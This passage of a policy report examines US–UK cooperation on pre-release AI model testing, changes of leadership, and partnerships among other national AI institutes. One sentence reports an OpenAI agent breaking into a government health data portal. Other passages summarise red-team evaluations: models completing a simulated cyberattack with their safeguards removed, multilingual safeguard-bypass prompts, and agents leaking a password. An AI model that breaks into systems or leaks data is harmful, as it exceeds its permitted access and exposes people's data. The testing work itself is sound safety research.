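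Britain's change of prime minister probably did not cause the halt, although Burnham had been in office for just 43 days when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. The decision was American, and the executive order and export controls behind it date from June, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. The June letter had no published exception for allied governments, so Starmer probably could not have avoided the September request by staying in office. A personal quarrel between the two countries' leaders is also an unlikely cause, because the same two were in office when access stopped and when it resumed.

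Research on alliances fits these events much better than any theory about elections. Leeds and Savun found that members break an alliance when its value changes, and Mythos had changed what Washington thought it had to protect. Keohane and Nye's account of officials who cooperate across borders also fits. The testers in the two institutes had worked together for two years with little attention from their superiors, and they lost control of the matter once the White House became interested.

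### Why the White House relented

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. In a speech the next day, Narayan described several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers "to retain access". The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN meetings in New York. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carried Bloomberg's account, reported that he credited the King's event with the breakthrough.

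Narayan, the named source for the lobbying, is also the person who did it, and ministers like to take credit for good news. The White House and the two American developers gave Reuters no immediate comment. Narayan's talks probably helped, but at least two other things were going on.

Washington may have relented because its reviewers had finished. It had made a temporary request that the companies wait for an American review, and Anthropic had said at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the government to bring in international partners as quickly as possible. However, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), summarising a Telegraph report, described a general permission for American developers to give Britain early access, which goes further than clearing a model or two.

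The administration's attitude to safety may also have been changing. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. Such incidents make skilled outside testers more valuable. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models. Reuters interpreted the reversal two days later as part of a softer line on international safety work. However, the only evidence linking these events to the reversal is their timing.

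The White House also gave up little by relenting. It had not published the request, so it had no rule to repeal, and it could make the same request again with a few phone calls. Narayan seemed to know this. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

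### What access followed

Narayan's announcement on 12 October was less informative than the headlines suggested. He confirmed that the UK institute was testing the latest models but named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report of the request had not named Google, so this test doesn't show that the restriction had ended. Access to the model was still a privilege, because Google had planned to limit it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Telegraph reported broader early access, to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

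Ministers had a reason to be vague about what access the institute had regained. Reuters noted, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that they had never confirmed the loss of access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

Better evidence arrived on 1 December, when the UK institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest cyberattack test. The test, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive research. The institute had spent five months building the test, and it was beaten the first time it was used. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, without human help. Both models carried out original security research on their own, which the testers had not seen before. The simulated network had no human defenders,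 so the result does not show that the models could break into a company that was actively defending itself. But the institute thought the models could probably do more than it had described.

The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Ordinary customers can't get such a version, so OpenAI must have cooperated, but this does not prove that the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

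The Telegraph's report is weaker evidence about Anthropic's models, because it described access the institute would get, not a test it had run. The Straits Times reported that after the OpenAI results, the institute planned further tests with models from other companies.

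## How much does the cooperation depend on particular people and offices?

The cooperation depends more on which office makes the decisions than on who holds a post. Both ministers who signed the 2024 memorandum left office within ten months, and both institutes have changed director since then, the American one repeatedly. No departure has visibly stopped the testing. The September 2026 interruption came after a different American office gained control over access to new models. Individuals seem to matter most after a problem has already arisen.

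### Who left, and when

| Post | Holders between April 2024 and December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Secretary | Gina Raimondo, to January 2025; then Howard Lutnick |
| Director of the US institute | Elizabeth Kelly, to February 2025; Collin Burns, for four days in April 2026; Chris Fall, to July 2026; then Arvind Raman, acting |
| British minister responsible for AI | Michelle Donelan, to July 2024; Peter Kyle, to September 2025; Liz Kendall, to July 2026; then Kanishka Narayan |
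| Director of the UK institute | Oliver Ilott; Adam Beaumont, interim, from September 2025; Henry de Zoete, by September 2026 |
| Chair of the UK institute | Ian Hogarth, since before its founding and still there in July 2026 |

When the institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, Donelan had been out of office for four months and Raimondo had two months left. By the time the institutes tested Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025, both had left office. Kelly, the first American director, was also gone, having left about two weeks after Trump's inauguration. She later joined Anthropic. Goodwill between Donelan and Raimondo therefore can't explain why the work continued. It may help to explain how the work began, although the British government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced a partnership with the US institute in November 2023, five months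 before the two ministers signed their agreement.

The US institute's leadership was much less stable in 2026. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, and the White House forced him out four days later. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. He was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, by the count in Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

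The administration gave no reason for Fall's resignation, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. That explanation is convenient for the department, but if it is true, the department gave the job to someone it did not expect to keep while Washington was deciding who could use Mythos. Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head on top of his main job. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the institute still had none in November.

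The partnership lost people on both sides on the same day, Monday 20 July 2026. Burnham became prime minister and Kendall left the government, as Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*. In Washington, the administration confirmed Fall's resignation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

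Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released its Kimi K3 model only the Friday before. The two institutes must therefore have done almost all of their joint evaluation of the model after these departures, unless Moonshot gave them early access, which seems very unlikely. They did the work with an acting director in Washington and a department closing down in London. The work was politically easy, but it is still the best evidence that the institutes can cooperate without settled leadership.

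### What the British reorganisation did

When Burnham abolished the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AI strategy and the UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce joined them at the centre of government. Narayan, a junior minister under Starmer, was promoted to attend Cabinet, with a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department.

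Many people who knew the institute expected trouble. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Hogarth, the institute's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) quoted a consultant who had given up on doing any work with the government before September or October. Another consultant, Rachel Coldicutt, told Ball that technology officials would have to talk to three times as many people and "start building relationships all over again".

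The change seems to have done little harm to the institute's testing. About six weeks later, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release. There were some signs of the predicted delay. For example, the Commons committee that asked for a meeting in July waited until September for a date. The website was also still out of date on 30 November, when the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on a page that placed the institute inside the abolished department. Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter with de Zoete, was by then a director as well.

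The reorganisation may have helped in the dispute with Washington, because the institute already belonged to the prime minister's side of government when it lost access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Burnham told the Commons in September that Narayan's seat at the Cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI. But he was defending his own decision, and Ball found it unclear how much of the newly divided AI work Narayan would oversee. We also can't know how the old department would have handled the dispute.

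A minister from the abolished department signed the 2024 memorandum, and the Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the changes does not mention the institute's agreements with other countries. The Cabinet Office presumably inherited those agreements with the institute, but an uncooperative American official could later question who represents the British side.

### The American institute's line to the White House

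In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that an unnamed White House office had become an informal boss of the US institute. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not respond to specific questions, according to the version ABC News published. The account gives few details, but it is consistent with the earlier report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House.

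Critics worry that political appointees could change the institute's findings, or withhold them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do such work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, objected to the secrecy. In the full story, published by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, he noted that the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He thought these appointments showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, to be decided at the executive's discretion and out of public view.

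If the UK institute can't tell whether someone in the White House has softened an American test result, it has to repeat the test itself, and sharing results then saves much less work.

Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable, because distance from the White House has not protected the institute. In June, officials briefed Fall on what Anthropic's models could do, and his staff apparently tested one of them days before the export controls took it offline. Transformer judged that this had little influence on the decision to impose the controls, which resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and NDTV noted that the institute was not among the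 participants. With so little influence in Washington, the institute can't do much there for its British partner.

Britain had already tried something similar publicly. In August 2025 Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. According to the government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute, and report directly to Starmer and the technology secretary. The UK institute went on publishing its work. The American arrangement has no published terms, and it began after the American institute had stopped publishing its assessments. It could bring that institute influence, but outsiders would be unable to check what the institute had given up in return.

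### Ties between ministers

Ministers produced the 2024 memorandum, and a minister led the talks before the October 2026 reversal. Unlike testers, ministers can get a decision from the leaders of another government.

Ministers' departures have done surprisingly little harm, probably because a minister's contacts come mostly with the job. Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal less than two weeks after Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary. A new minister can get a meeting with their counterpart by asking, but at first they lack knowledge of the subject and of what each side has already conceded. That knowledge matters more in a dispute than at a signing ceremony.

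Narayan is the main example of continuity among the politicians. He had been Starmer's AI minister for most of a year when Burnham promoted him, so he already knew the institute and the companies when Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. A new appointee would have had six weeks to learn the job. Washington had less continuity. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's two leading AI advisers at the start of his term, both stepped down earlier in 2026, so British officials who had got to know them needed new contacts, although Sacks kept a seat on an advisory council.

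### Ties between technical staff

Testers at the two institutes have done nearly all of the work the memorandum was meant to produce. They chose comparison models together, found out why their scores on the same test differed, and wrote a paper on attacks against AI agents, all without needing a minister's attention once the work had begun.

When a tester leaves, the loss is usually gradual, because several people know the methods and the software remains. Some testers have stayed through every change in leadership. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the US institute under Biden as head of AI safety and was still there in July 2026.

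The cooperation is at risk if many staff leave the institutes within a short time for better-paid jobs at AI companies. The UK institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic version of a New York Times story from May 2026. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The AP noted departures at the US institute without giving a number. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that he wanted the US institute to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. This is a sensible way to attract experts who would not make a career in government, but it also means that many of the British testers' contacts will leave every few years, so each contact needs to introduce a successor before going.

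If three senior American officials move to the White House, the British testers might gain acquaintances close to the people who decide on access. Or they might lose their best contacts at the institute to jobs that don't involve sharing results with foreigners. The outcome will depend on what the White House wants the officials to do.

### Ties between an institute and a developer

An institute needs a relationship with developers to get access to models, because only developers can supply them. These relationships have also made the models safer. Davies told the New York Times that his team reports the weaknesses it finds, and that the companies try to fix them and report back. The US institute's relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to the Biden years, and they gave it an ally in June 2026, when OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the institute's power.

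The cooperation can survive one person's departure if enough people on each side take part. An official who goes to work for a developer, as Kelly did, may help it, because someone at the company then understands how the government tests. But an official who hopes for such a job has a reason to go easy on the company.

Officials can also lose their positions because their ties to a developer are too close. Burns's background at Anthropic made him well qualified to test its models, but it was also apparently why he lasted four days. British officials have not had this problem because their government was not feuding with any of the main developers.

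Good relations have limits, too. In September 2026 de Zoete wrote that his institute was speaking to Anthropic every day, and it still did not get Mythos 5.1. A developer that needs the US government's permission to sell its products will put that government first, however good its relations with the British testers. At the end of November, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind himself and planned to call OpenAI's, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Calls at that level may get him franker answers about risk, but they don't remove the companies' dependence on Washington.

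### The case for people and the case for paper

Someone who finds a dangerous flaw can phone a colleague abroad whom they have worked with before, whereas an official channel may take days. Personal ties also make it easier to share sensitive findings. An agreement can permit two institutes to share them, but somebody still has to judge whether the recipient will handle them carefully, and that judgement comes from having worked with them.

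Personal ties may be most valuable for repairing a breakdown. The Technology Prosperity Deal had stalled and gave Britain no scheduled occasion to complain in September 2026, so Narayan had to find the right people to talk to.

The best argument for a formal agreement is that a successor inherits it. Raman had no part in creating the partnership, but when he took over the institute in July 2026, it had a signed memorandum, a named counterpart in London, and a newer deal, signed by his own president, that includes work with the British. He could continue the partnership without having to justify it from scratch. If it had rested only on his predecessor's friendships, he might not have known whom to call, and running an agency would have left him little time to find out.

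An agreement also gives officials an accepted reason to talk to their foreign counterparts. In an administration that removed a director over his former employer, an official who regularly discusses secret tests with foreigners is safer if doing so is part of the job. Contact based only on friendship lacks that protection and might attract suspicion.

Neither argument helps much if the decision moves to an office without the document or the personal relationships, as seems to have happened in the summer of 2026.

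### October 2026 as a test

The lobbying would probably have failed without an established institute. Narayan was asking the White House to let American companies give their most dangerous models to a foreign government, and he could offer in return the UK institute's record of finding weaknesses in such models. The institute's skill had already earned it access to Mythos, which Anthropic gave it in April before anyone had to lobby. Washington may still have agreed for purely diplomatic reasons, in which case the institute benefited from the decision but did little to bring it about.

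There is less reason to think the memorandum would have restored access by itself. It was in place throughout the interruption and did not prevent it. It appears to contain no promise of access to unreleased models, so Narayan could not accuse the Americans of breaking it. Neither NDTV Profit's account of the reversal nor LBC's mentions the memorandum. The lobbying may not have been essential either, because the American review might have ended without it.

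During the dispute, the British government also announced that Leung would give up both of her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The announcement came on 23 September, the day before the press revealed the White House's request. She was perhaps the government's best-connected technical official, and it had not yet chosen another adviser for the prime minister. Access came back less than two weeks after she stepped down. But according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, so this shows only that the partnership could manage with less of her time.

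### What the evidence cannot separate

The US–UK record does not allow a proper comparison between the importance of particular people and that of the written agreement. That would require one partnership whose agreement survived while all its people changed, and another in which close colleagues worked together without a written agreement. The nearest to the first is spring 2025, when the institutes tested Claude Opus 4 together after both signatories and the American director had left, but many of the testers were the same. The nearest to the second is early 2024, when the UK institute tested a model before there was a memorandum, but there is no sign that the US institute took part.

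The public record also shows more of the role of individuals than of the memorandum, because ministers give speeches about their successful lobbying, while officials who send results to London under the memorandum get no news coverage. The record would probably look much the same to outsiders even if the memorandum were the main reason the cooperation continued.

Agreements also grow out of personal ties and create new ones. The AI Security Institute had worked with Google DeepMind for some time before they signed a research memorandum to expand that work. Britain's memorandum with Australia provides for staff exchanges between the two countries' institutes to strengthen their daily work together, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. After a few years of exchanges, it would be hard to say whether staff at the two institutes were cooperating because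 of the agreement or because they had once worked in the same office.

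## How has testing cooperation between other countries fared?

Most agreements between other countries have outlasted changes of government, but few have led to much testing. Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership in October 2026, after both had changed prime minister. The United States kept its links with Japan and South Korea, mainly for work on measurement and standards. The ten-member International Network has run most of the known joint tests outside the US–UK pair. The reports on its last two exercises do not list the United States as a participant.

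### Britain and Canada

Michelle Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, announced a partnership on 20 May 2024. Canada did not open its own AI safety institute until that November, so the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) was partly a plan to help a newcomer. The UK institute would share its priority access to Britain's public AI computers, and the two governments would "put measures in place" for secondments and work toward a memorandum of understanding.

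Three changes of government followed within 26 months, two in Britain and one in Canada, where Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal, in March 2025 and won an election the next month. Only Starmer's arrival changed the party in power. Carney also appointed a dedicated AI minister, Evan Solomon, so neither of the politicians who had announced the partnership was still responsible for it.

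The two countries renewed it on 13 October 2026, while Solomon was visiting London. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) carry the same text.

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Measures to help with exchanges and secondments | Exploring staff exchanges |
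| Testing | Sharing expertise to support each side's tests | Regular exchanges on methods; exploring coordinated evaluations |
| Computing | Sharing resources, including the UK institute's priority access | No equivalent |
| Sensitive findings | No equivalent | Sharing through Five Eyes channels |
| Standards | Regular exchange of information | Developing compatible standards and choosing priorities for common ones |
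| The US institute | A joint research programme with it | No equivalent |
| Memorandum of understanding | To be worked toward | No equivalent |

The governments' promise on staff exchanges has become weaker. They are still only exploring the idea, which suggests that few testers have changed places since 2024. The text now also mentions coordinated evaluations, but the governments have promised only to explore those too.

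The best addition is probably the use of channels from Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that grew out of the UKUSA agreement of 1946. If an institute finds that a model can help with a serious cyberattack, it can't describe the method in an ordinary email. Five Eyes already has secure systems and people cleared to use them, so the institutes don't have to build their own.

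It is unclear whether the two countries signed the promised memorandum. In the renewal they referred to an agreement "first signed in 2024", but in May 2024 they had only announced their intentions. They may have signed an unpublished document later that year. More likely, whoever drafted the renewal used "signed" loosely, since they would naturally have cited a memorandum by name.

Between the two dates, the clearest joint work was research funding. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute would give $1 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, led by the UK institute. This was a small share of a fund that already had CAN$29 million from other backers. Four Canadian projects nonetheless won grants of up to $165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks,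 2026). The Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, and Australia's institute has since joined the backers.

Both institutes also took part in tests run by the International Network, and in June 2026 the Five Eyes partners jointly urged organisations to act on AI-enabled cyber risks. There is no public record of Britain and Canada testing a model as a pair. This may be partly because the Canadian institute works through research programmes at two other bodies, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the National Research Council. Such an institute can add money to a British fund more easily than it can send testers to London.

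The changes of government don't seem to have harmed the partnership. Canada made its contribution four months after Carney took office, and the partnership had produced little publicly under Trudeau. The renewal also continued a policy set by Starmer's government. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). That was five months before the White House interrupted British access to American models, so the interruption can't have been the original reason for seeking to work with Canada, although it probably made the renewal more attractive.

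### Australia and Norway

The UK and Australia signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Kanishka Narayan signed for the UK and Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, signed for Australia. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries aim to share information on new capabilities and good testing practice, do joint research and support the International Network. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. The British announcement, DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, said the agreement would "open the door" to staff exchanges.

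Two months later Burnham replaced Starmer and abolished the department whose minister had signed the memorandum. This was a very mild test of the memorandum, because Labour stayed in power and Narayan kept responsibility for AI. Australian and British testers had also worked together the year before without a memorandum, so their next joint project won't by itself be proof that the memorandum led to it.

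The Norwegian agreement is newer and weaker. Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* in Oslo on 12 November 2026. They committed to "explore" six areas, including testing, computing and defence. On testing, the UK institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice and knowledge of what advanced models can do, with help from the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. The statement is not legally binding, and the work depends on each side's available resources.

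The Norwegian statement builds on a declaration that Starmer agreed with Norway's prime minister in December 2024, so Burnham's government was willing to continue its predecessor's project. But the UK institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, while the business department coordinates the Norwegian agreement for Britain, so the coordinating officials have less reason to notice if the testers never meet. Narayan was also the British minister responsible for all three 2026 agreements, so none of them has yet had to survive his departure.

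Other pairs of countries are starting to cooperate without Britain or the United States. Australia and Canada have agreed a memorandum between their institutes on exchanging evaluations and doing joint research. The Australian Government's *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety* announced the memorandum while Australia's institute was still being planned. The two countries had already led joint work within the Network on the risks of AI-generated content.

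### The United States with Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Safety Institute has kept the same executive director, Akiko Murakami, under three prime ministers, all from the Liberal Democratic Party. Fumio Kishida announced the institute in December 2023, and it opened the following February, according to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). Shigeru Ishiba succeeded him in October 2024, and Sanae Takaichi followed a year later.

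South Korea went through a much harder political change. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office the following April, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party succeeded him in June. *South Korea and U.S. Establish Bilateral AI Working Group* (Werner, 2024) describes a working group on AI standards and research that the South Korean and US foreign ministries started in April 2024, under Yoon and Joe Biden. Within 14 months of its start, political opponents had replaced both presidents.

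The Trump administration kept both partnerships. Michael Kratsios signed a technology deal with Japan on 28 October 2025 and one with South Korea at about the same time. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) notes that neither is legally binding. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) describes both deals in nearly the same terms, as refocusing the institutes' partnerships on "metrology and standards innovation".

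The Governments of Japan and the United States' *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), which is public, gives the institutes a new mission of promoting AI innovation by fostering a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". They are to work on measurement and industry standards, and to improve understanding of advanced models and of AI in particular sectors, so that more people adopt AI. The deal mostly resembles the British one of the previous month but, unlike the British one, doesn't mention exchanging staff between the institutes. Neither deal mentions joint tests.

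The Japanese deal is better protected than the British one in one way, because it took effect once both sides had signed, whereas the British deal depended on progress in a trade arrangement. An American negotiator annoyed about Japanese tariffs can still urge the president to end the deal, but can't argue that it never took effect.

For Japan, the refocusing may have changed very little. Its best-known work with the Americans under Biden was already on standards, and produced a pair of "crosswalks", documents that match the terms in American guidance on AI risk to those in Japanese guidance. The Japan AI Safety Institute still listed crosswalks among its activities in its annual report for 2025, along with research on how the United States combines AI governance with cybersecurity. The American and Japanese institutes are not known to have tested a model as a pair, before or after Trump's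 return, so testing between them cannot be said to have collapsed.

There is little evidence of work since the deals. In January 2026 NICT (2026), a Japanese communications research institute separate from the AI institute, held a workshop to strengthen US–Japan collaboration on AI security. In March the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) cited the technology deal as the basis for cooperation on biotechnology and drug supplies. The deal is clearly still active, but this is little evidence of whether the part on AI testing is.

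Kratsios and Bae Kyung-hoon, the South Korean science minister who had signed the deal, agreed at a summit in India in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry it out (Digital Today, 2026). MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) lists AI as one of seven areas. The working group gives officials a reason to meet, which the British did not get when their own deal stalled, but it took four months to agree to set one up.

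Both Asian institutes have also made agreements directly with American developers. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 29 May 2026 to exchange views on evaluation and cybersecurity and look for ways to cooperate, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). South Korea's institute and Anthropic went a little further, agreeing to cooperate on safety evaluations of models and AI agents, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026). Neither deal is known to promise access to unreleased models.

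### The United States and the European Union

Cooperation between the US and the EU was mostly discussion, even at its most active. The Trade and Technology Council, a forum of senior ministers and commissioners, set up a dialogue between the US institute and the EU's AI Office in April 2024. Officials from the two bodies met that July and discussed topics including how to label AI-generated content. Trump's return seems to have ended the council's ministerial meetings, and no later session of the dialogue is publicly known. Neither side appears to have announced an end to the dialogue. It seems to have lapsed quietly, as non-binding arrangements can, although officials may have kept talking without publicity. The AI Office has done its known joint testing through the International Network.

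### The International Network and its three exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent that ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy supported the statement but did not join the Network. Kenya joined although it had not been part of the statement. The ten founding members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). The United States hosted the meeting and was the first chair.

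In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and their experts met every week. They used a set of maths problems, on which Singapore's score jumped after debugging, and a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on the reading test the Americans scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. The Americans had written more detailed instructions and let the model reason step by step. The US institute also ran a test in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

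The second exercise tested models in multiple languages. Australia's government dates it to 10 February 2025 in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Nine members took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They translated about 700 English prompts, on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards, into nine other languages. Singapore put the prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model and human annotators from the institutes both marked the answers.

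Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against attempts to bypass the safeguards. The model that marked the answers missed some subtle harms, so institutes still needed people who spoke the language. This is a good argument for a network, since few governments employ both Telugu-speaking and Kiswahili-speaking testers.

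The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents and involved the same nine members. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In one kind of task, an agent had to post messages from a file, one of which contained a password. The safe course was to leave that message out or ask the user. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for one model and 23% for the other. The best results in the previous exercise were around 99%.

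Those pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent also failed if it could not operate a tool well enough to finish a harmless task. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended this way. France's institute concluded that a single overall pass rate was extremely hard to interpret, which seems right.

Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking skills. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on public challenges, and other members helped read the records of what the models had done. Doubling the text a model could use on each attempt produced almost no extra successes, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Faults in the test machines affected 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may be too low. As they had expected, the institutes learned more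 about testing than about the models.

### What the Americans did after the first exercise

The United States probably did not take part in the second and third exercises, but this is not certain. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten participating countries, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* mentions "9 other members". Both numbers match the Network's full membership, which includes the United States. The institutes may have counted members instead of participants, or the Americans may have helped without putting their name to the results.

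If the Americans did stay out, the change of president only partly explains their absence from the second exercise. That exercise was finished three weeks after Trump's inauguration, so much of the work must have taken place under Biden. By July 2025 the new administration had had six months to join in and apparently had not, although it let its institute test Claude Opus 4 with the British that spring. It may have considered testing a new American model more useful than checking translations.

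The United States returned to a prominent role in December 2025, when it hosted the Network in San Diego. Members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the American and British institutes had from theirs. Britain became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

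By then the American purpose had changed from running tests with other members to influencing how they test. In February 2026, NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus* (2026) that the US institute took part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values", and that it would "advocate for U.S. interests". NIST also said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of the US institute's own work. The members' first full guidance, completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, also builds on an American document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

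### Did the Network help when a two-country link weakened?

The Network helped somewhat to sustain US–UK cooperation. Its San Diego meeting took place about two weeks before British officials confirmed that Washington had suspended the US–UK technology deal. Two months into the suspension, the American and British institutes both published the consensus from that meeting. The Network had no trade condition attached to it, so the dispute over food and digital taxes gave neither side a reason to stop.

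The Network also gave countries other partners. In 2026, South Korea's institute and Singapore's tested whether AI agents leak data during ordinary work, when no attacker is involved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) traced the idea to a problem they had noticed in the third Network exercise. This is the clearest case of joint testing by two institutes outside the US–UK pair, and it came after a change of governing party in South Korea. The European office lost its regular dialogue with the US but could test AI systems' hacking skills with the UK and Australia.

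The Network could not replace access to new American models. Its published exercises used models already available, mostly ones anyone could download, and it had no part in the talks that restored British access in October 2026. It may also be doing less testing. Its members produced guidance and essays in 2026, but no fourth joint exercise is publicly known.

| Partners | Date and form | Changes of government since the first date | Latest known joint work |
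|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada | Announced partnership, May 2024; renewed October 2026 | UK: Starmer (new party), Burnham (same party); Canada: Carney (same party) | Research grants, February 2026; Network exercise, July 2025 |
| UK–Australia | Memorandum, May 2026 | UK: Burnham (same party) | Network exercise, July 2025, before the memorandum |
| UK–Norway | Statement of intent, November 2026 | None | None known |
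| US–Japan | Crosswalks, 2024; memorandum, October 2025 | US: Trump (new party); Japan: Ishiba and Takaichi (same party) | Network guidance, July 2026; no two-country test known |
| US–South Korea | Working group, April 2024; memorandum, October 2025 | US: Trump (new party); South Korea: Lee (new party) | New working group agreed, February 2026; no two-country test known |
| US–EU | Dialogue, April 2024 | US: Trump (new party) | Network guidance, July 2026; no recent dialogue known |
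| Singapore–South Korea | Joint work through the Network, from November 2024 | South Korea: Lee (new party) | Joint test of agents, 2026 |

### How much of this is low stakes?

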